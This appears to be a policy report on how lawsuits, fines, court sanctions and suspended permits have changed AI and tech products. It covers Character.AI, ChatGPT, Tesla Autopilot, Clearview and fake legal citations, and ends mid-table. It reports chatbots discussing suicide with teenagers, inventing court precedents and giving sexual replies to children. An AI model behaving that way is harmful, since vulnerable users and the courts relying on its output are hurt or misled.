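Where claimants must prove an alternative design, they have to name a change and show that it would have worked and that the company could reasonably have made it. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a competitor's filter, an earlier version of the same model or a lower cut-off on an existing classifier. Experts can test any of these by replaying the conversation up to the point where it went wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 replays on each version, the original gives a dangerous answer 80 times and the alternative 10 times. Suppose the alternative also refuses 40 in every 1,000 harmless requests that the original would have answered. The jury then has to decide whether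 the added safety is worth the lost usefulness, which is the same decision the product team faced. The experts can run this test only if the company has kept the version the victim used, so claimants have good reason to ask early for it to be preserved.

Sometimes a product already contains the safer alternative. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT refused to reproduce copyrighted text but kept talking with their son about suicide. If a jury accepted this, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it couldn't build firm refusals.

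A company might hesitate to fix a product during a lawsuit because the fix could look like an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 removes most of that risk by barring claimants from using a later safety measure to prove that the earlier design was defective. They can still use it to prove that the measure was feasible if the company disputes this.

All of this applies only if a chatbot counts as a product. In *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe considers the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* the most important so far. The suit concerns the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead, but treated the app as a product only insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters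 expressed. That distinction steers claimants towards features such as age checks and reporting tools, and away from the wording of any one reply.

### What companies changed, and when

Five cases about AI products or their training data show how rarely a company waits for an award before it acts.

| Case | Harm | Lawsuit | Main change | Award or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old, February 2024 | October 2024 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Settlement in principle, January 2026 |
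| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old, April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025; age prediction, January 2026 | None before either change |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Fatal crash, April 2019 | 2021 | Stronger driver alerts, December 2023 | $243 million verdict, August 2025 |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Wrong advice about a fare, November 2022 | 2023 | Chatbot missing from the website by February 2024 | C$812, February 2024 |
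| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Copying of pirated books, from 2021 | August 2024 | Purchase and scanning of printed books, from 2024 | $1.5 billion settlement, September 2025 |

After Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, the company first made small changes, including pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). More families sued. A year after the first suit, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes a two-hour daily limit that shrank over the following weeks, an age-estimation model built in-house,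 and outside identity tools such as Persona. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters.

The company credited regulators, safety experts and parents, and the lawsuits were only part of the pressure. California had passed its law on companion chatbots two weeks earlier, and American senators had just proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The restriction also cost the company fairly little. Adults kept the open-ended chat, and the chief executive said at the time that under-18s made up less than a tenth of users, so the company was in much the same position as the one in the last column of the earlier table. Child safety advocates praised the move, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages and about harms to other users.

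The Garcia case ended before a jury could consider any alternative design. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case after the settlement and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the terms. The families presumably received money, but the settlement left engineers at other companies without a finding about which feature was at fault.

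OpenAI moved faster, publishing a post on the day the Raines sued that acknowledged its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promised parental controls. The controls arrived about a month later. They let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model that predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day the person is active. The Raines had asked the court to order parental controls and age verification, along with automatic endings to conversations about suicide methods and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI voluntarily adopted versions of the first two but not the audits, which would have let an outsider measure whether anything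 had improved.

In the Raine case, the publicity and the lawsuit came at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to build age prediction. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that better age checks would let the company relax its restrictions on adults. That reason will outlast the lawsuit, so the feature is more likely to survive than one built only to satisfy a court.

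### An award without a redesign

In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who was pressing the accelerator. The claimants argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kind of highway it was designed for and monitored drivers more closely. They could cite a working alternative, because General Motors already limited its own hands-free system to mapped highways.

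The jury put the total harm at $129 million and assigned a third of the blame to Tesla, or about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore has to pay about $243 million, which is roughly a day of its revenue and about 5.7 times its share of the harm. Damages at that multiple would give Tesla the full incentive to prevent such crashes if it expected to pay for about 18 percent of them. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has contested it.

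Tesla made the most relevant changes to Autopilot before the verdict, when it strengthened driver alerts in a December 2023 software recall that followed a federal safety investigation. It announced no redesign in response to the verdict. It did settle at least two other Autopilot lawsuits afterward, which suggests that the award raised the expected cost of going to trial. Tesla later dropped the Autopilot name in California, but that followed a state regulator's case about its advertising.

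An award can also be too small to make a company change its system. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death, and it wrongly advised that customers could claim the bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, C$812 in total. Journalists around the world reported the airline's argument, and the embarrassment probably did it more harm than the bill. Reporters could not find the chatbot on the website soon after the ruling, but it is unclear when Air Canada removed it or whether the ruling was the reason. A year before the ruling, an employee had responded to Moffatt's complaint by saying that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

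### Paying for the books but keeping the model

The largest sum in the five cases, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, had no direct effect on any model. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law, but that fair use did not cover the company's permanent library of pirated copies. Kempe writes that fair use "doesn't sanitize unlawful data sourcing". Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval that September.

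The settlement therefore put a price on how a developer acquires data. At an assumed $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought those 480,000 books for under $10 million. A developer that expects to pay $1.5 billion if caught would save money by pirating them only if the chance of getting caught were below about 0.6 percent. The real break-even point is somewhat higher, because buying and scanning paper books also takes staff and time. The theory predicts that developers will buy or license books, and many have signed licensing deals. But Anthropic had started buying and scanning printed books in bulk in 2024, before it was sued, so the lawsuit may have confirmed a decision that the company's own lawyers had already influenced.

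The payment gave engineers a reason to change where they get data, but not how models use it. It covered only past conduct, so authors can still sue over future copying or model outputs.

### A company too poor to pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and CNN reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, reported that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Even $100 million in assets would have covered only about a year of losses at that rate. An award of $129 million, the harm the jury found in the Tesla case, would have exceeded the company's total assets.

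The lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI collapsed. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. As Koebler reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company said that legal costs had contributed but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. In 2026 it replaced models its users liked and added filters, age checks and many advertisements, changes that 404 Media attributed to both poor economics and regulation. An outside observer could not tell which changes the company had made for safety and which for financial reasons.

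Bankruptcy also limits what claimants can recover. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asks to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The buyer would not take over old lawsuits, and anyone with an unsettled claim would have to seek a share of the sale money alongside other creditors. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. A hearing to approve the sales is due on 7 and 8 December.

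The new owner will be liable for harm it causes after the sale, but it is a limited liability company, so its investors can normally lose only what they put in. Unless it has substantial assets or insurance, the threat of damages will influence it about as much as it did the $20 million company in the example. Orders and conditions of sale work better here because their force does not depend on the company's wealth. Bot Mutiny reported that a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in October that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Under the terms announced in December, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

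Claimants can also look for a richer defendant. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google rehired Character.AI's founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to its technology. Much of that money went to the startup's shareholders, so people who later sued the startup could not reach it. Garcia also sued Google, and the judge let claims proceed that it had supplied components for the chatbot and knowingly helped the startup. Google then joined the settlement. If rulings like this become common, large companies will have a reason to check the safeguards of the small ones they finance or equip.

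### Europe's new product liability rules

Even a wealthy company may never have to pay damages if the injured person cannot get its records. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) tries to address this problem for defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive and counts software as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market from that date.

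Software makers used to have a defence against liability for defects that arose after a product left their hands. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. If users discovered in 2028 that a certain phrase made a chatbot launched in 2027 describe methods of self-harm, and the developer did not fix the problem, it could not escape liability by proving that the chatbot was safe at launch. It could still argue that scientific knowledge during its period of control was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may withhold that defence. Claims generally expire ten years after the product's launch, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. Developers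 therefore have a reason to keep repairing old models or to shut them down.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. This could have mattered in the Tesla case, where Tesla said that it could not find certain data from the crashed car, and an expert for the claimants recovered it from the car's own computer. Under the directive, a claimant without such an expert could ask the court to presume a defect if the missing data was at the company's disposal.

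Courts will also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules that protect against that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. They can presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This last presumption may matter most for AI, because a parent would have great trouble proving why a neural network gave a particular answer. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but will probably need dated test results and a record of which version was running. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to keep records, while deletion orders may discourage them from doing so.

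Contract terms cannot limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. Hyperdimensional notes that American software companies offer products as is and disclaim liability in terms that customers cannot negotiate. Warnings can still help a company in court, as they did for OpenAI in the American defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. They may also have some effect in Europe, where courts must consider a product's presentation and instructions when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect.

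The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would not cover Moffatt's fare or discrimination in housing ads. It also leaves the size of awards largely to national law, and European courts rarely award anything like American punitive damages. In the earlier formula, the directive raises the chance of payment but has little effect on the average payment. If better access to evidence raised the share of injuries that led to payment from 10 to 40 percent, the $30 million safeguard would save the company $20 million. The company would still not buy it, but it would buy a safeguard with the same effect that cost $15 million.

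### When suppliers leave the market

Critics of liability argue that it makes companies abandon useful products along with dangerous ones. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo tested this claim with medical implants. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, thousands of patients sued over failed jaw implants, and the manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. Alarmed by these cases and by lawsuits over silicone breast implants, several large polymer suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

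In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical technologies before and after this increase in risk. This method, difference-in-differences, uses the other technologies to estimate how implant patenting would have changed without the added risk. They found that implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other technologies. Patenting of polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not change significantly.

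The suppliers made very little money from implants, so they could leave that market at almost no cost and go on inventing for other customers. The implant makers, who depended on the materials, bore the loss. In response, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998, which lets companies that only supply materials leave implant lawsuits early. The study measures patents rather than patients' health, so it does not establish whether people were worse off, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous.

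Liability can also have a narrower and more useful effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of medical devices by Galasso and Luo, found that the decline after litigation did not spread to other categories of device and that companies' patenting did not slow. Litigation also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. This is compatible with the earlier study's result, because a manufacturer that depends on selling a device has to improve it to stay in business, whereas a supplier with many other customers can stop selling.

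Companies that supply AI models are in DuPont's position when they sell cheaply to a small customer with a risky use. Suppose a clinic pays a model developer $3,000 a month to run a counselling chatbot. If the developer sees a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 million judgment, its expected liability is $50,000 a year against $36,000 in revenue, so it would do better to turn the clinic away. Kempe suggests that AI companies use contracts to prohibit high-risk uses such as mental health and to make clients cover the cost of lawsuits over those uses. A developer that follows this advice protects itself but does not make its model safer for a distressed person.

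The comparison with Teflon has limits. DuPont could not alter the material once a surgeon had implanted it, but a developer that hosts its model can monitor how customers use it, add a crisis filter for all of them at once and spread the cost. Such a developer therefore has more reason to redesign than DuPont had. Also, a clinic that loses its supplier can download an open-weight model and run it itself, perhaps without the safeguards of the model it lost.

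## Fines and court sanctions

A company pays damages only if an injured person sues and wins. A regulator or court can fine it for breaking a rule even if no injured person sues. The money goes to the state, and a statute usually fixes the maximum. American statutes often set a sum for each violation, which is how Meta's penalty in New Mexico reached $375 million. European statutes often set a share of the company's turnover (total sales), so the same breach can cost a large company a thousand times more than a small one.

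A regulator can fine a company even if its victims never sue, but a ceiling on fines based on turnover does not depend on the harm. A company with €10 billion in sales and a 3 percent ceiling risks a fine of at most €300 million, whether it hurt a hundred people or a million. Regulators often pair the fine with a corrective order requiring specific changes. If the product then improves, either the fine or the order could be the cause. The two are sometimes issued years apart, in which case the dates help to separate their effects.

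### The AI Act's ceilings

The European Union's AI Act sets different maximum fines for different breaches. For a large company, the maximum is a fixed sum or a share of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximums in the table come from *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, an independent guide, and most of the dates come from Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

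| Breach | Ceiling | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned purpose | €35 million or 7% | Yes; the ban on "nudification" tools joined the list on 2 December |
| Failing to tell people that they are talking to an AI, or to mark AI-generated content | €15 million or 3% | Yes, since August 2026; systems already on sale had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
| Breaking the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | €15 million or 3% | No; the rules start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
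| Giving authorities misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | Yes |
| Breaking the rules for developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Yes, since August 2026 |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Fines for small firms are capped at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, so a start-up with €4 million in turnover could be fined at most €120,000 for a breach in the 3 percent tier.

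The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, can also charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. This power covers AI systems under the office's own supervision, such as a chatbot whose maker also trained the model. At the top rate, the daily charges exceed a fine of 3 percent of annual turnover after 219 days (0.03 ÷ 0.05 × 365). The charges resemble the Dutch daily penalty against xAI but have no fixed cap.

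Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can also fine a model developer that withholds documents, refuses access to a model for evaluation or ignores a request to fix a problem. That could produce the outside testing that the New Mexico decree lacks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission appears not to have fined a model developer yet. National authorities, which enforce much of the rest of the law, are further behind. Gao notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

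### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

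In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the ban, and OpenAI restored the service on April 28. By then it had published a notice about the personal data it used in training, and a form that let Europeans object to that use, even if they had never opened ChatGPT. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to give a birth date. On April 25, OpenAI had also given users worldwide a setting that kept new conversations out of training and deleted them after 30 days.

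These changes took about four weeks, and nearly all of them were to forms and settings, while the model stayed the same. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not correct the model's false statements and offered deletion instead. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it had to write certain names, including that of Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board. OpenAI had probably added a filter in response to privacy requests. Such a filter prevents false claims about a person, but it also blocks true ones and any mention of other people with the same name.

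In December 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT returned to Italy, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The violations included training without "an adequate legal basis", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, which implies revenue of roughly €750,000. The fine was well under 1 percent of the company's worldwide revenue in 2024.

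OpenAI appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The annulment covered both the fine and the order to run the campaign. The court found that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, but did not clear the company of wrongdoing, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Under EU privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment in 2023 but set one up in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision.

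OpenAI changed ChatGPT long before the fine, so the fine cannot explain those changes. The emergency order had more force because it closed a market immediately, other European regulators were considering action, and the conditions for reopening were easy to meet. OpenAI still lets users keep their conversations out of training. Outsiders can see this option but cannot check whether the training data excludes those conversations. The age check was weaker, since a child could enter a false birth date, and OpenAI did not start predicting users' ages until January 2026, after the Raine lawsuit. The annulment's lesson for other companies concerns corporate structure rather than engineering, since opening an office in another EU country during an investigation may defeat the fine.

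### Italy and Replika

The Garante had used the same method in February 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot from the San Francisco company Luka. It found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and gave sexual replies unsuitable for children. Within days Luka disabled erotic role-play worldwide. Many users were distressed, and in March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, told Reuters that the Italian order had nothing to do with the change. The timing gives reason to doubt this, but nobody outside the company can confirm why it made the change.

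In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its ban if Luka added age checks to Replika, including a waiting period to stop children who had been refused from immediately trying again with a different birth date. The regulator then tested the checks, and when it fined Luka €5 million in 2025, it reported that they still had several faults. This test makes the case more informative than most, because it shows that a ban and two years of supervision had restricted children's access, but not reliably. It is unclear whether Luka has paid the fine.

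### Clearview AI

Both Italian orders worked by controlling access to the Italian market. Clearview AI, an American company, had much less business in Europe for regulators to restrict. It collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, converted the faces into searchable data and sold police forces a tool for identifying strangers. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch regulators imposed fines and late penalties totaling about €96 million. Several also ordered the company to delete data on their countries' residents.

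Clearview did not pay. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, attributes this to the company's lack of any establishment or assets in the EU. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had sent no proof that it had obeyed the deletion order, but this penalty was no easier to collect than the original fine. Britain's regulator also fined the company £7.5 million, lost an appeal over whether it had jurisdiction, and then won on that question in October 2025.

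Clearview could filter its data by location, at least crudely. In 2020, when it faced lawsuits under an Illinois law on biometric data, it told a court that it was blocking photographs whose embedded location data pointed to Illinois, and websites with the state's name in their addresses. Most photographs carry no location data, so the filter missed many. American courts could, however, reach the company's assets and customers. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview also agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to any police force in Illinois. European regulators obtained no comparable change in what the company collects.

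European regulators had more success with Clearview's customers than with the company, because they could collect fines from organizations in their own countries. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organizations using it would be breaking the law. These measures shrank Clearview's European market, but Europeans' faces probably stayed in the database, where American police could search them.

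### Lawyers who file invented cases

When a chatbot invents a legal precedent, a judge can likewise punish the lawyer who filed it, but the company that built the chatbot is not a party to the case. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Charlotin's public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

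Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote about the case at the time, recalled expecting the publicity to deter other lawyers. But by 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, the French researcher who runs the database, had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

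Penalties have become heavier and often depend on how the lawyer behaved after someone noticed the error. The table's sources are Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, and, for the last row, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

| Case | Penalty | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, June 2023 | $5,000 and letters to the judges | The lawyers stood by the fake cases |
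| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, including legal fees | The correction deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | The lawyer was not forthcoming |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each, and six months' suspension from that court | The lawyers did not admit using AI when they corrected the brief |
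| A federal case in New York, October 2026 | Nearly $39,000, after sanctions that ended the case | The lawyer gave opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect |

Large penalties are rare. Of 587 American entries involving lawyers in October, Vaquill AI counted 158 with a dollar figure, and the median was $3,000. If checking a brief's citations takes three hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, the check costs $900. A $3,000 penalty alone would justify that cost only if skipping the check carried at least a 30 percent chance of punishment. Suspension, losing the case and being named in the newspapers are probably stronger deterrents, but a lawyer who trusts the chatbot does not expect any of them.

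### What changed in firms, rules and research tools

Law firms responded mainly with instructions. After a judge caught Morgan & Morgan lawyers citing invented cases in early 2025, the firm emailed its more than 1,000 lawyers to warn that doing so could get them fired. The American Bar Association told managing lawyers in its 2024 ethics guidance to set clear policies on AI. Banning only ChatGPT would miss part of the problem, since Vaquill AI found between 30 and 40 American entries that named a product sold to lawyers.

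Court rules have changed less than the number of cases might suggest, because lawyers already had a duty to check what they sign. Some judges began requiring certificates about AI use in 2023. The Fifth Circuit decided against requiring them throughout its region, but the Ninth Circuit required them for two years from the firm it sanctioned in *Lnu*. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in 2026 so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

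The technical remedy is to connect the model to real court records. Many legal products use retrieval-augmented generation, which retrieves documents from a database before writing an answer. This reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. A 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in leading legal research tools, though those figures predate the models of late 2026. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an assistant sold with the Westlaw database, and the Sixth Circuit said that the risk remained even with trusted suppliers.

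Checking whether a case exists is easier, because a program can compare each citation with a list. Since 2024, the nonprofit Free Law Project has offered software that compares citations with the more than 18 million in its collection, and it now lets several AI assistants search its records directly. Westlaw and its rival Lexis have started adding notices to decisions that mention invented cases, so that later readers do not mistake them for precedents. No judge has ordered such features. Lawyers' fear of sanctions gives suppliers a reason to sell them, but suppliers would want accurate products anyway.

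Looking up a cited case can confirm that it exists, but not that the brief describes it accurately. The Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In a Delaware dispute, a lawyer corrected an AI-edited brief by removing the quotation marks from invented quotations, but left the inaccurate descriptions in place (Brinsa 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). Hicks points out that only a careful reading of the cited case catches this kind of error.

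### Has the number of cases fallen?

Charlotin's database lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by 23 November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Some of this decline is only apparent, because rulings take time to reach the database. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to have been rulings from earlier quarters. The third-quarter total will probably rise as more rulings are added.

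The High Court in London warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cited fake cases could face contempt proceedings, but fake citations in Britain show no sign of falling. One tracker's count of suspected and confirmed cases rose from 76 on 3 September (Matthew Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 on 28 October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Better detection may account for part of the rise.

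If the worldwide decline is real, it happened even though lawyers' use of AI has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Punishment alone did not stop the earlier growth in cases. Sanctions began in 2023, and American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 that year to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. Sanctions may have made lawyers more careful than they would otherwise have been, but no study has compared similar courts with strict and lenient judges.

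### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can also sanction a party that destroys evidence, or order a party to preserve it. In 2025, the New York Times and other news organizations were suing OpenAI for copying their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete those conversations. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

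OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the American court's order to preserve evidence required its engineers to interrupt that process for consumer accounts and for most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. They moved the preserved material to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The order did not cover enterprise and education customers, or businesses whose contracts provided for no storage, so the company had to run different deletion rules for different customers. The order also suspended the 30-day deletion that OpenAI had promised users in April 2023, a feature it had introduced partly because of pressure from Italy's privacy regulator.

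OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, and the company returned to its usual deletion schedule. It still had to keep the chats it had already saved from April to September of that year, and to continue preserving logs from accounts the news organizations had identified. In a separate dispute over evidence, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

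The temporary order left no lasting safeguard in the product, but it gave OpenAI a reason to store less data that it could read. In November 2025 the company said it planned to encrypt conversations so that even its staff could not read them. Encryption would protect users from future litigants seeking their chats. It would also leave less evidence for a family trying to prove what a chatbot told their child, and could make it harder for OpenAI to detect dangerous conversations.

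## Suspended permits, recalls and conditional return

Italy's emergency order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within four weeks, while the later fine led to no changes and a court annulled it. A fine costs the same whether the company fixes the fault this month or next year, but a company that loses permission to operate immediately loses its income from the product until the authority is satisfied.

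Suppose a product brings in $2 million a day, and a fix will take 60 days, or 50 if the company spends an extra $10 million. The company gains nothing by hurrying if it faces a $50 million fine, but if the product is suspended until the fix is done, finishing 10 days sooner brings in $20 million for the extra $10 million. A suspended company also has a strong incentive to say the fix is finished before it is, so whether the remedy works depends on what the authority accepts as proof.

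### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented example of a conditional return. One of the planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, a program that pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane on 13 March 2019, after China and the European Union had done so. It did not yet know the cause, but it acted because satellite data and wreckage showed that the two flights had behaved alike.

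Boeing had been working on an MCAS update since the first crash and expected to finish it within weeks, but more problems emerged. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault in a flight-control chip could push the nose down, and that recovery might take too long. Boeing then rewrote the software so that the plane's two flight-control computers check each other. Previously, only one had been in charge on each flight. Engineers also found bundles of wiring that ran too close together.

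The FAA issued a binding directive in November 2020 that set out the required fix. MCAS now compares the readings of two sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never so strongly that a pilot cannot overcome it by pulling back. Airlines had to install the software, move the wiring, test the sensors, adopt new emergency procedures and fly each parked plane before it carried passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator.

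FAA pilots tested the fix over three days of flights in mid-2020. Regulators from Canada, Europe and Brazil did their own reviews, and the FAA published a draft of the directive and answered public comments. It lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. The FAA still inspected every new MAX itself, a job it had previously delegated to Boeing, and began handing some of this work back only in 2025.

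The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, or about $32 million a day. In 2021 Boeing also paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million for deceiving the FAA about MCAS, less than the cost of eight days of the grounding.

The tests the 737 MAX had to pass before returning to service covered little besides flight controls. The FAA had proof that Boeing had fixed MCAS, but this did not show that its factory was assembling planes correctly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it.

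An AI product is harder to validate this way. The 5.5-degree rule produces the same result every time, whereas a model or classifier fails at some rate, and the company may replace it within months.

### Four AI products

None of the four AI cases below went through all of Boeing's stages.

| Product | What the authority stopped or threatened | What the company had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
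| Cruise's driverless taxis | Permits to run without a driver in California, October 2023 | Steps that the state did not publish | The permits never came back |
| Tesla's Autosteer | Nothing; a recall by software update, December 2023 | That the cars had received the update | More crashes and a second federal inquiry |
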